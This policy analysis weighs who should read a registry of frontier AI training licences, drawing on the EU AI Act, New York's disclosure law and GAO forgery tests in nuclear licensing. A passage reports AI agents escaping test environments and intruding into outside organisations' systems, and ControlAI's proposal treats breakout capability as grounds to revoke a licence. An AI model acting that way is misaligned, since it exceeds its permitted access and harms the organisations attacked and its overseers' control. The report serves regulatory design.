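# Public or permissioned: who should be able to read a registry of frontier AI training licences

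## What would a registry of AI training licences record, and who would read it?

A registry of AI training licences would be an official list of the permissions that governments had granted for the largest AI training runs. No international registry exists, because there is no international licence for training AI. Several groups have proposed licensing, and any scheme would need a list so that the companies supplying computing power could tell real licences from forged ones. The scheme's designers would have to decide whether to open the list to everyone or only to governments and the data-centre companies that act on the licences. An open list may expose forgeries and let outsiders check on the authorities that grant licences, but it may also reveal a developer's plans to its rivals. How serious these effects would be depends on what each entry contains, which depends in turn on what a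 licence permits.

### What the licence would cover

Training is the stage at which a developer produces an AI model. Software runs a very large amount of text, images or other data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce that error, repeating this for weeks or months. Engineers count the total arithmetic involved, called "compute", in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations that a chip or data centre performs each second.

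A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable models of its time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times his figure for GPT-2. He thought a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was possible by 2030.

Belfield favours regulating models by compute mostly because of timing, though governments would rather regulate them by what they can do. People often discover a model's abilities only after the training run or after release, when a thief may already have copied the weights, whereas a developer has to plan and pay for its compute beforehand. Few firms can afford enough compute, and Belfield estimated that international rules could concentrate on five to ten companies. He also compared the AI supply chain with the nuclear one.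 Many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list.

Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. A developer with a better algorithm could reach the same ability with fewer FLOP, and Belfield grants that large algorithmic gains, or training spread over many places, would weaken the case for his scheme. If a registry relies on a compute threshold, training runs below it get no licence and no entry, so letting more people read the registry would not reveal them.

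Lawmakers have set different compute thresholds for regulating AI models. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its developer has used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Neither law requires developers to get permission before starting a training run. Developers that cross the threshold must manage risks and report to the authorities, and some of those duties result in public documents.

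### Permission, and the company that checks it

A training licence would go further, giving its holder an authority's permission to carry out one training run within stated limits. The central limit is the compute cap, the largest number of FLOP that the holder may use. The issuer, which could be a national regulator or an international body, grants, changes and withdraws licences. Belfield sketched a gradual route to such a system. Companies would begin by notifying the government of a planned run. Later they would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as the builders of nuclear power plants do. In time regulators might approve each run before it starts, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

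As Biometric Update reported in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argued in November 2026 for a lighter arrangement in place of licensing. Developers would notify a regulator in confidence, assess and reduce the risks, and give different users different levels of access where a model has serious cyber capability. Under his plan, an operator would have no licence to check, and a public list would contain little.

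*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes turning national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, into independent regulators. A developer would need a licence for any training run above 10^25 FLOP. To get one, it would have to present a detailed plan for reducing risks, including a procedure for shutting down a system that proves unacceptably dangerous. If the developer then built a system with a prohibited capability, such as the ability to break out of its designated environment, the regulator could revoke the licence, delete the system and pursue the developer under criminal law.

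ControlAI would also require a separate compute licence for any cloud provider or data centre operating above 10^17 FLOP/s. Licensees would have to track their hardware and establish who their customers are. The threshold is low enough that a centre running nonstop at 10^17 FLOP/s would take a little over three years to reach 10^25 FLOP. A developer would need about ten such centres to get there in 120 days, so the rule would cover suppliers that are too small to host a frontier run alone but large enough to host part of one.

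In a licensing scheme, a supplier of this kind is the operator, meaning the cloud provider or data-centre owner that must see a valid licence before supplying compute. ControlAI proposes no register and does not spell out how an operator would check a customer's training licence. In a natural sequence, the issuer would study the developer's plan, grant the licence and enter it in the registry. The developer would then give the licence number to an operator and ask for chips. The operator would look up the entry and check that it names the same company and the right site, that its dates cover the job, and that the job fits under the cap. If everything matched, the operator would supply the compute, and it would stop if the issuer later suspended the licence. A certificate brought by the customer could not replace this lookup, because the customer has a motive to alter it and it does not change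 when the issuer withdraws the licence.

The sequence breaks down across borders, because an operator in one country may face a licence from another and no institution has authority over both. ControlAI's regulators are national. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to harmonise and monitor domestic rules, but it has not been created. The World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 38 states have signed, exists to share experience and technology, align national strategies and run joint research, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). Licensing is not among these purposes. Even national permits are only proposed in the United States, where Congress has not passed the bill that Wilkins (2026) describes in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would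 Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Under the bill, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, a term that the department's head could redefine as the technology changed.

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories want mandatory testing before companies deploy their models, and they ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The United States, China and Britain did not sign, and the Hindustan Times notes in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that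 the call is not binding and specifies no thresholds. Washington preferred self-policing. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) reports is voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the latest dates, from a meeting on 3 December, as the end of that month for an external auditor at each company and 31 January 2027 for a board committee to review compliance. Six governments and ten companies had promised on 9 November, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations and create a public repository. These commitments would make test results public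 but would not show who had permission to train.

### A specimen record

A licence record is the registry's entry for one licence. The specimen below is invented, along with the companies and places in it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Licence number | TL-0417 |
| Holder | Marlpit AI |
| Issuer | The AI regulator of State A |
| Compute cap | 10^27 FLOP |
| Dates | 1 March to 28 June 2027 (120 days) |
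| Operators and sites | Fennick Cloud, at Harrow Fen in State A: up to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Osier Data, at Port Selby in State B: up to 4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Safety conditions | Shutdown procedure in place; independent evaluation after every 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP; weights protected to security level SL3 |
| Status | Active |

Marlpit's cap is a hundred times the EU threshold and fifty times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Spread evenly over 120 days, it comes to roughly 10^20 FLOP/s, a thousand times the speed at which ControlAI would start to license data centres. Anyone who can see both the cap and the dates can do this calculation, which is one reason the choice of readers matters.

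The cap has to be split between the operators. Otherwise, Fennick and Osier could each supply the full allowance in good faith, and Marlpit would get twice that amount. An issuer could instead keep a running total of the compute used, but every operator would then have to report its supply during the run, and the record would show Marlpit's progress in real time.

The safety conditions are based on the two proposals. ControlAI's requirements include a shutdown procedure, and Belfield expects independent evaluators to test models throughout training. SL3 is the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A company that meets it can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders from stealing the weights, but not the intelligence service of a capable state. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached SL3. The status field would change from active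 to suspended, withdrawn or expired.

The record leaves out the model's design, the training data, the price, and the safety case, which would stay in the issuer's files. An outsider reading the entry would learn that Marlpit had accepted conditions, but not whether the issuer had examined Marlpit's plan closely.

### Who would want to read it

Fennick Cloud has the simplest need. It wants to know, on the day Marlpit asks for chips, whether TL-0417 is real and still active, and whether it covers this customer at this site for this amount. Later it wants to hear at once if the status changes. It does not need to see anyone else's licence.

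State B, by contrast, wants assurance that State A is not approving dangerous runs without proper scrutiny, or conducting a secret one. It can learn almost nothing about that from a single record. It needs to see every licence State A has granted, with caps and conditions, to compare them with one another and with what it knows about State A's data centres. State B also has its own operator, Osier Data, acting on a foreign licence.

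A journalist would also look for patterns, such as the regulator dropping conditions for favoured companies, and for gaps, such as a newly released model with no licence. A rival developer would look first at the cap and the dates, which together suggest how large Marlpit's next model will be and when to expect it.

The forger is a developer without a licence who tries to get an operator to supply it by inventing a licence number or posing as Marlpit. The spy works for a foreign service or a criminal group and wants the model's weights. The fields useful to the spy are the two sites, the weeks in which the model will be there, and the level of security to overcome, which a journalist might skip.

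These roles overlap in practice. States employ spies, and Google both trains frontier models and rents out data-centre capacity, so it could be an operator in one transaction and a rival in the next.

### Three ways to open the record

Anyone can search and browse the records in an open registry. In a permissioned registry, only accredited operators and states can read them. A lookup-only registry answers questions about one licence or model that the asker already knows of, and nobody can browse it. Fennick would enter the licence number, the customer's name, the site and the amount of compute, and would get a yes or a no. The table assumes that anyone can query the lookup-only registry and that it returns only that answer, but a designer could loosen or tighten these rules.

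| Reader | Open registry | Permissioned registry | Lookup-only registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fennick Cloud | The whole record, and everyone else's | The same | Confirmation that TL-0417 is active and covers this job |
| State B | The whole record, and everyone else's | The same | Confirmation of licences it already knows about; no totals |
| Journalist | The whole record, and everyone else's | Nothing | Whether a known licence is valid, or a known model has one |
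| Rival developer | Cap, dates, sites and operators | Nothing, unless it is also an accredited operator | Confirmation of what it already suspects |
| Forger | Real numbers and names to copy | Nothing, without help from an insider | Whether a stolen or guessed number is live |
| Spy | Sites, dates and security level | Nothing, unless an accredited state or a source inside an operator passes it on | Confirmation of what it already suspects |

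An issuer can decide when a record is readable as well as who can read it. Delayed disclosure means publishing all or part of a record after a fixed time or event. State A's regulator might publish the number, holder and status of TL-0417 on the first day, the cap when Marlpit releases the model, and the sites only after Marlpit has moved the weights elsewhere.

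## What do existing AI laws and proposals make public?

No current law includes a licence like Marlpit's, but some laws require developers to tell the authorities about very large models, and lawmakers have had to decide who else may read these filings. Under the EU's AI Act, developers notify the European Commission, which must publish a list of models. From January 2027, New York will collect a statement from each large developer and publish a list of companies. Neither law requires the public list to show how much compute a developer may use, or where and when it will train.

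### The notice to the European Commission

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, apply to the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts online access, downloads and cloud services as placing a model on the market, along with internal use that is essential to a product or service for other people. A developer that kept a model for its own research and sold nothing in Europe that was built on it would apparently not have to notify the Commission, however much compute it had used. A training licence would apply to the training run itself, wherever the developer planned to sell the result.

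Article 52 of the EU AI Act covers models that pose "systemic risk", the legal term for risks of large-scale harm such as biological incidents, cyberattacks or loss of human control. A model usually falls under the article when its total training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks, after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*). The notice must include information showing that the model has met or will meet the threshold.

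The phrase about a future crossing can require a developer to give notice while it is still planning a run. Marlpit would reserve chips for 10^27 FLOP before it started, so it would already know that it was going to pass the threshold, and its two weeks would begin then. If the two weeks ran only from the crossing itself, Marlpit's notice would still come early in the run, because at an even pace it would pass 10^25 FLOP on the second of its 120 days. The wording matters more for a smaller run, such as one for a model of GPT-4's size, which on Belfield's estimate would cross the threshold at its halfway point.

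Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the same two starting points, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* shows. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says more plainly that providers must give notice "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models".

The provider can continue training without waiting for the Commission to answer. The Commission can intervene afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, request access to a model for testing, require the provider to reduce risks, restrict or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover.

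A provider can contest the classification when it files. It may argue that its model, although over the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk, for instance because it is less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider cannot delay them by filing a weak case.

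The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. It can do this for models below the threshold that have comparable abilities, and for models whose providers did not notify it. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons.

The European Commission can catch a provider that has not reported a model only if it learns that the model exists. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes a tool for whistleblowers, another for complaints from the public, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, promises to keep what it receives through all three confidential.

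### The list of models

The exchanges described so far are between the provider and the Commission. For the public, the last paragraph of Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, while protecting intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act does not specify what information the Commission's public list of models must include. A list of names would satisfy it, without compute figures or any description of providers' safety measures. The article also sets no deadline for adding a model, so the Commission could list one on the day the provider notifies it or wait until the model's release. The exception for trade secrets could support waiting, since the existence of an unreleased model may be commercially sensitive. The article leaves open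 whether the Commission would disclose that it had withheld an entry.

The Commission's pages from the summer of 2026 do not point to a published list of systemic-risk models. Its page for Article 52, which carries the text as it stood on 27 July, links to the relevant recitals and guidelines but not to a list. Its announcement of the start of enforcement came with a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content, but mentioned no list of systemic-risk models. In its explanation of the new powers, the Commission reports that the AI Office has received information from providers since 2025, but does not mention a list. One may exist on a page that none of these link to, though that would be an odd place for a document meant for the public.

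Even with a complete and current list, an outsider couldn't tell why a model was missing. The provider might have broken the law by not reporting it, or might have persuaded the Commission that the model was harmless, in which case the model would lose its classification and its place on the list. The Commission might have withheld the name as a trade secret. Or the model might have been released before August 2025, which gives its provider until 2 August 2027 to comply. A journalist would have to ask the Commission which of these applied. A registry could remove some of this doubt by showing a status for each decision, including "exempt" and "withheld", as the status field of TL-0417 does for a suspended licence.

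The AI Act also provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, which a reader might confuse with this list. These systems are products or tools with a particular use, and the areas that can qualify include border control and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, providers will have to register them in the EU database. These rules apply from 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, after lawmakers postponed them in 2026. Registration depends on what the system is for, regardless of the compute behind it. A small model that helps to screen migrants could need an entry, while the largest model in the world would need none until somebody built it into a high-risk system.

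### What providers must publish themselves

According to the Commission's FAQ, the Act gives different readers different documents. A provider must keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data, computational resources and energy consumption, and give it to the AI Office on request. National authorities can ask the AI Office to obtain it for them. Companies that build on the model receive separate documents on its intended tasks and how to integrate it. The public gets a summary of the content used for training.

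The compute figure, the main item in a licence record, is in the confidential file. The public document covers training data, mainly so that copyright holders can find out whether a developer used their work.

These summaries offer an early test of requiring AI developers to publish information. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, searched for them as enforcement began. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 summaries and judges, on a preliminary analysis, that 20 more models should have had one. The lab graded 38 of the summaries, mostly at C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The grades depend on the lab's own reading of the Act, but several of its complaints are about plain facts. For example, the official template includes a question about which web domains the provider crawled, and no provider had named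 the specific sites.

Finding the documents was also hard. The lab expected a simple search to be enough, but it found some summaries, including those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral, more or less by accident on separate pages. OpenAI had put its summary in a general help page about the AI Act. Only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, appeared to have published anything. An official register at a single web address would solve the search problem at little cost, whether or not its more sensitive fields were public.

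The lab also struggled to tell which models a summary covered. Google had published a single document for the "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", while Anthropic and Mistral had separate ones for models in the same family, often with important differences between them. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders could not tell whether this was a breach or whether OpenAI had made Sol from Luna, in which case one summary could be enough. Licensing by training run would give each record a clearer subject, but the public would also need to know which released models came from each run, and the specimen record has no field for that.

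Despite these faults, the lab could do its count without official access, by comparing the models on the market with the documents that should accompany them. Nobody outside the Commission can do the same for notices under Article 52, because nobody outside knows which providers have filed. The method has limited use for training licences, however, because it works only for released models. An unlicensed run in a private data centre leaves no product to compare with a list, at least until its developer releases the model.

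*EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that, according to an AI Office official, some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, including through the data summary. The Office had no power to compel them then. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, four weeks after gaining that power.

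### Who received the Commission's questions

One group of requests concerned safety, external testing and the monitoring of models after release. According to Mondaq, the other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. But the Commission's figure at the time was more than 30 companies across both subjects, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said that about 10 companies were asked about safety and about 20 about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her numbers fit the Commission's total, so Mondaq probably applied that total to the second group alone.

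On 1 September the Commission declined to name the recipients or the countries where they were based. By 9 October, nearly six weeks after the Commission had sent the letters, Virkkunen had named two of the recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, in an interview with the German news agency dpa. She said the recipients also included several Chinese firms, which she did not name (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

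The requests followed a summer in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from test environments. In July agents running on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had intruded into the systems of three organisations. Under the AI Act, providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but these reports do not go to the public.

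In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which cases had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had filed reports, but told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

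Virkkunen's account is the best evidence so far on how the EU's confidential channel works in practice, but it is thin. She did not identify the cases she learned of through the press, so nobody can check whether providers failed to report them or reported them after a newspaper did. Publishing companies' reports would not supply facts that the companies themselves lack. Her account does show a regulator with binding powers relying partly on information that was already public, some of it from developers' own announcements. That supports keeping a second source besides the filings, though it need not be a public register.

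The same caution applies to training licences. State A's regulator would know what Marlpit and Fennick Cloud had told it. If both were mistaken or dishonest, the file would be wrong whether or not it was public. Publishing it would let more people see the error, but someone would still have to know enough to object.

### New York's list of companies

New York's law comes closer to a licence in form. Under section 1428 of the General Business Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. It must also pay its share of the cost of running the scheme. Because the ban covers development, the duty to file can apply before training. But the section gives the state office receiving the statements no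 power to refuse one because it objects to the developer's plans.

The statement is mostly about the company. It has to contain:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- its principal address and the address of each office in New York;
- its owners, which for a private company means everyone with a stake of 5% or more, now or in the past five years, and for a public company everyone with 50% or more;
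- three people whom officials can contact.

The office can demand further information, so it could ask about compute, but the section does not require it to. A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information in the statement changes materially. A new training run would not by itself require a new filing, because none of the required items concerns a particular run. Marlpit could file in January and begin the run under TL-0417 in March without telling New York about it.

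The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. Section 1428 does not settle whether the public can also read the statements themselves, including the ownership information, which is the most revealing part. Excluding contact details would be unnecessary if lawmakers had intended the list to contain only company names, which hints that the office may publish more. However, the office is required to publish only a list of developers.

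A journalist could still use the list to check whether a company known to be training frontier models in New York had filed. The list would not show whether the company trained safely or how large its models were. The penalty for not filing, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid share of the costs and any other penalties that apply under the same article. That is small compared with the EU's maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover, so the embarrassment of being visibly missing from the list may do as much as the fine to make a large company file.

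### Confidential notice instead of licensing

Federico Fusco's plan for confidential notice would give the public less information than either law. According to Biometric Update, he argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threats everyone else faces before anybody commits an offence or has an incident to report, so a regulator needs a warning before then. The additional duties would apply only if a model had serious cyber capability and its use would foreseeably expose others to harm. This limit spares smaller developers and security researchers from broad rules.

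Fusco therefore wants a risk rating for the model as the developer will actually deploy it, with its safeguards and its access to tools. He would revisit the rating after an update or a failure of the safeguards. Much of this cannot be known when a training run begins, so a registry of training licences could record that a run had permission but could not contain the rating. The regulator would also learn little about exposure from a list of compute caps.

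He would also have evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest but keep confidential any findings that could help an attacker. There is a strong case for keeping such findings secret, because attackers could use a published weakness before anyone repairs it. The case is weaker for the fact that a developer has notified the regulator, which reveals no weakness. If notifications were also secret, outsiders could not see who had failed to notify, as is now true of the EU's notices.

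Some diplomatic proposals would share information among governments but not with the public. The signatories of the September call for control of frontier AI ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention that would start with cooperation on testing methods and cross-border incident reporting. As Biometric Update describes them, neither proposal includes a public register, so this kind of exchange would help State B but not the journalist.

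The table compares these arrangements by what the developer files or the authority publishes, who can read it, and whether it concerns a training run or a finished model.

| Regime | What is in it | Who can read it | Run before training, or model afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice, Article 52 | Proof that a model meets or will meet the threshold, and any arguments against classification | The Commission | Either; due within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross |
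| EU list, Article 52 | Models with systemic risk; no other fields required | Anyone, except for trade secrets and other protected information | The model; no date set for adding it |
| EU technical documentation | Architecture, training process, data, compute and energy use | The AI Office on request, and national authorities through it | The model, including how the provider trained it |
| EU training-data summary | Summary of the content used for training | Anyone | The model, once it is on the EU market |
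| EU incident reports | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The model, including incidents during testing |
| New York statement, from 2027 | Names, addresses, owners and contacts | The state office; public access to the statements is unsettled | The company; due before it develops a model in the state |
| New York list, from 2027 | Developers that have filed | Anyone | The company |
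| Fusco's proposal | Notice and risk assessment for models with serious cyber capability | The regulator | The model, as the developer will deploy it |

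## Does a public register stop forged and misused licences?

The EU and New York lists offer little evidence about forgery, because neither law creates a licence that a supplier must see before a sale. The American trade in radioactive materials offers more, because buyers need a licence. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, have posed as buyers in three operations, which GAO reported in 2007, 2016 and 2022. Each time, they found sellers willing to accept an altered or forged licence. Whether an open register would have stopped them depends on the kind of fraud they used.

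### Four frauds

Suppose that Tallow AI, another invented developer, wants chips from Fennick Cloud for a run that no careful regulator would approve.

Tallow could invent a licence with a number that no issuer ever assigned. Fennick would find no entry under that number and refuse the job, so its own lookup is enough. Outside readers cannot help, because the forged licence exists only in the messages between Tallow and Fennick, not in the registry.

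A forger could also invent the issuer. In shipping, fraudulent registries register ships under a country's flag without its permission, and the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, collects details of genuine registries from governments. Osier Data, in State B, would need something similar for training licences, because it might not know which office in State A grants them, and Tallow could build a convincing website for a regulator that does not exist. A short public list of genuine issuers would solve this without revealing any developer's plans.

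Tallow could instead alter a real licence. If State A had allowed it 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it could change one digit on its copy and ask Fennick for 2 × 10^26. Fennick would catch the change if it compared the request with the cap in the registry, but not if it checked only the number and the name. Tallow could also leave the licence unaltered and use the full cap at each of several operators, unless the record divided the cap between them, as TL-0417 does. In either case, an outside reader of the registry would see a correct entry.

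Tallow's third option is to pose as Marlpit. It would present TL-0417 as its own, every field would match, and the lookup would confirm the licence. To protect itself, Fennick would have to establish who its customer is, which it cannot do from the licence alone. Outside readers would again see a true entry. Marlpit could notice the fraud if the registry alerted it whenever an operator checked its licence, and this would not require public access.

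Finally, Tallow could get a licence it should not have by bribing an official or finding a careless one. Fennick's lookup would confirm the licence, because the issuer did grant it. The lookup would also confirm an entry that a hacker or dishonest clerk had added without the issuer's approval. In these cases the false information is in the registry itself, so outside readers might find a problem that the operator's check cannot.

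### How much do extra readers add?

If n people independently read a false entry, and each has a probability p of noticing that something is wrong, then all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one notices is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The case for an open registry is that with more readers, someone is more likely to spot a forged or misused licence. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of spotting one, a hundred readers have a 63% chance between them and three hundred have a 95% chance. A permissioned registry would have fewer readers, but they would probably know more. Twenty accredited readers with a 5% chance each would have a 64% chance between them, about the same as a hundred members of the public.

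The formula applies only to false entries in the registry. Only the operator sees an invented or altered licence, and the operator is almost certain to detect it by quickly comparing it with the registry. Letting more people read the registry does not improve the chance of detection.

Even for improper grants, the formula overstates the chance of detection, because readers depend on the same facts. They spot a bad grant by comparing the entry with something else they know, such as that the company has no staff or that there is no data centre at the address. If no such fact is public, readers can't detect the bad grant, however many there are. The chance of detection is therefore s × [1 − (1 − p)^n], where s is the chance that a revealing fact is public, and it can never exceed s. If such a fact is public for one improper grant in ten, the hundred readers above have a 6% chance of catching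 a given one, and a million readers have a 10% chance. A single inspector who could read the developer's safety case and had a 30% chance of spotting the flaw in it would be more likely to catch the grant than the whole public.

Extra readers also raise false alarms. If each of a hundred readers has a 0.1% chance of wrongly challenging any given genuine record, about one genuine record in ten will draw a challenge from at least one reader. The issuer would have to answer those complaints while looking for the real fraud among them.

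### Checks on buyers of radioactive material

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses buyers in some states and has passed the job to state governments in others, which it calls agreement states. NRC (2026) reported about 2,700 licences of its own and 20,000 from 40 agreement states. GAO's investigators were interested in material that terrorists could use in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactivity with conventional explosives. The International Atomic Energy Agency sorts quantities of such material into five categories, and a US seller's duties depend on the category.

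| Category | Quantity, relative to the least that can cause permanent injury | Does a national system track it? | What the seller must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times or more | Yes | Confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator, directly or through the License Verification System |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 times | Yes | The same |
| 3 | 1 to 10 times | No | Choose one of several checks, which include obtaining a copy of the licence |
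| 4 and 5 | Unlikely to cause permanent injury | No | The same as for category 3 |

The License Verification System, which the NRC opened in 2013, is close to a permissioned registry. Regulators and sellers use it, and it draws on one database of licences and another that tracks each category 1 or 2 source from manufacture to disposal. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) explains that a seller can use it to confirm that a licence is genuine, that it covers the type and quantity of material, and that the buyer's recorded stock is within the limit. If the buyer already holds too much, the seller gets an error message and has to contact the regulator.

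Checking a buyer's licence and recorded stock before a sale deals with both altered licences and repeated use of a genuine one. In an AI registry, a running total of compute would take the place of the stock record. The stock record can be out of date because companies have until the end of the next business day to report a transaction, so a buyer who ordered from two sellers on the same day might pass both checks. An AI registry could avoid this by making each operator reserve part of the compute cap before supplying any chips.

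The protection is much weaker below category 2. The system contains a category 3 licence only if the issuing state chose to enter it in the central database. Only four of 37 agreement states kept all their licences there in 2016, and 13 of 39 kept their lower-category licences there by 2024, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024). No one tracks category 3 stocks centrally either, so a seller cannot learn from the system how much a buyer has already bought elsewhere.

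### Three undercover operations

Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, described the first operation to a Senate subcommittee. Late in 2006 the investigators incorporated two companies that existed only on paper, one in a state where the NRC issues licences and one in an agreement state. They applied to buy a type of construction-site machine that contains small amounts of americium-241 and caesium-137. The NRC's examiner asked for corrections by telephone and accepted a faxed promise that the machines would return to the company's office before going to a new site, although the company had no office. The licence arrived about four weeks after the application.

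The investigators then altered the licence so that it appeared to allow unlimited purchases, taking the wording from public information, and faxed it to two suppliers. Both offered to sell, and one offered a volume discount on twice as many machines as the investigators had asked for. A representative of one supplier said his company compared an order with the limit on the faxed page but did not ask the NRC whether it was accurate. The two orders together would have reached category 3.

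The other application failed to produce a licence, because the agreement state's examiner said that she would visit the office first. The investigators withdrew.

By the time of the second operation, the NRC had told its own offices and the agreement states to visit every unknown applicant. GAO's investigators rented vacant units for three fictitious companies and left them empty, so that a careful inspector would turn them down. Two regulators refused. One asked for a state business licence that the company didn't have, and could not confirm the work history the investigators had invented for its safety officer. The other wanted to see a secure storage container and warning signs in place before granting a licence. The third accepted the company's promises to do all this later and handed over the licence at the end of the visit.

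With that licence, the investigators got a signed commitment from one seller. They then altered a copy and got a second seller to agree as well. Each source was just below the category 2 threshold, but together they exceeded it. Neither seller had to verify the licence with the regulator, because each order was category 3.

In the third operation, the investigators bypassed the regulators. According to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, they set up five shell companies with websites, in four states, and made counterfeit licences from images found on the internet. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two American sellers accepted the forgeries, sent invoices, took payment and shipped category 3 material. The earlier operations had ended once a seller promised to supply material, but this time the investigators met the deliveries, checked that they had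 come from the right sellers, and refused them, so the material never left the shipper's control.

A foreign seller caught the same trick when the investigators were ready to buy, because it contacted the agreement state to verify the licence. The state recognised the forgery and alerted the FBI, which contacted GAO. American rules did not require the seller to check, and checking could lose it the sale. The NRC also mentions a third order that failed because of a fraudulent licence, which is probably this order.

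Across the three operations, six sellers agreed to supply the investigators, and the only seller that GAO describes as contacting a regulator exposed the fraud. The cases are few and GAO chose sellers that suited its purposes, so they cannot be used to estimate how often American sellers would accept a forgery or how often criminals try to use one. They do show that a private check with the issuer can work, and that sellers may skip it when the law lets them.

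The License Verification System itself has been tested less. GAO did not try to buy category 1 or 2 material in 2022, because sellers would have had to verify the licence. The system may have deterred the investigators, but they did not test it with a forged licence. GAO also warns that a confidential version of its report contains information that could weaken even the stricter checks the NRC was then planning.

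An open register would have given these sellers a quicker way to check a licence than calling an official, including for licences missing from the central database. The EU's EudraGMDP database of medicine manufacturing authorisations is open to the public, so a wholesaler can compare a supplier's certificate with the regulator's entry without accreditation. But the American sellers could already have checked by contacting the regulator, and they did not. GAO's recommendations after the three operations include compulsory checks, better tracking and licences that are harder to forge, but not public access to the records.

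### Why the gap remains

The NRC's staff have tried twice to bring category 3 into the system. In 2009 they recommended tracking category 3 sources, and the commissioners split two to two. In December 2022 the staff proposed requiring sellers of category 3 material to verify a buyer's licence through the License Verification System or with the issuing authority. The commissioners announced in March 2024 that they could not reach a decision, and the NRC dropped the proposal on 2 April (Federal Register, 2024). GAO then asked Congress to impose the requirement.

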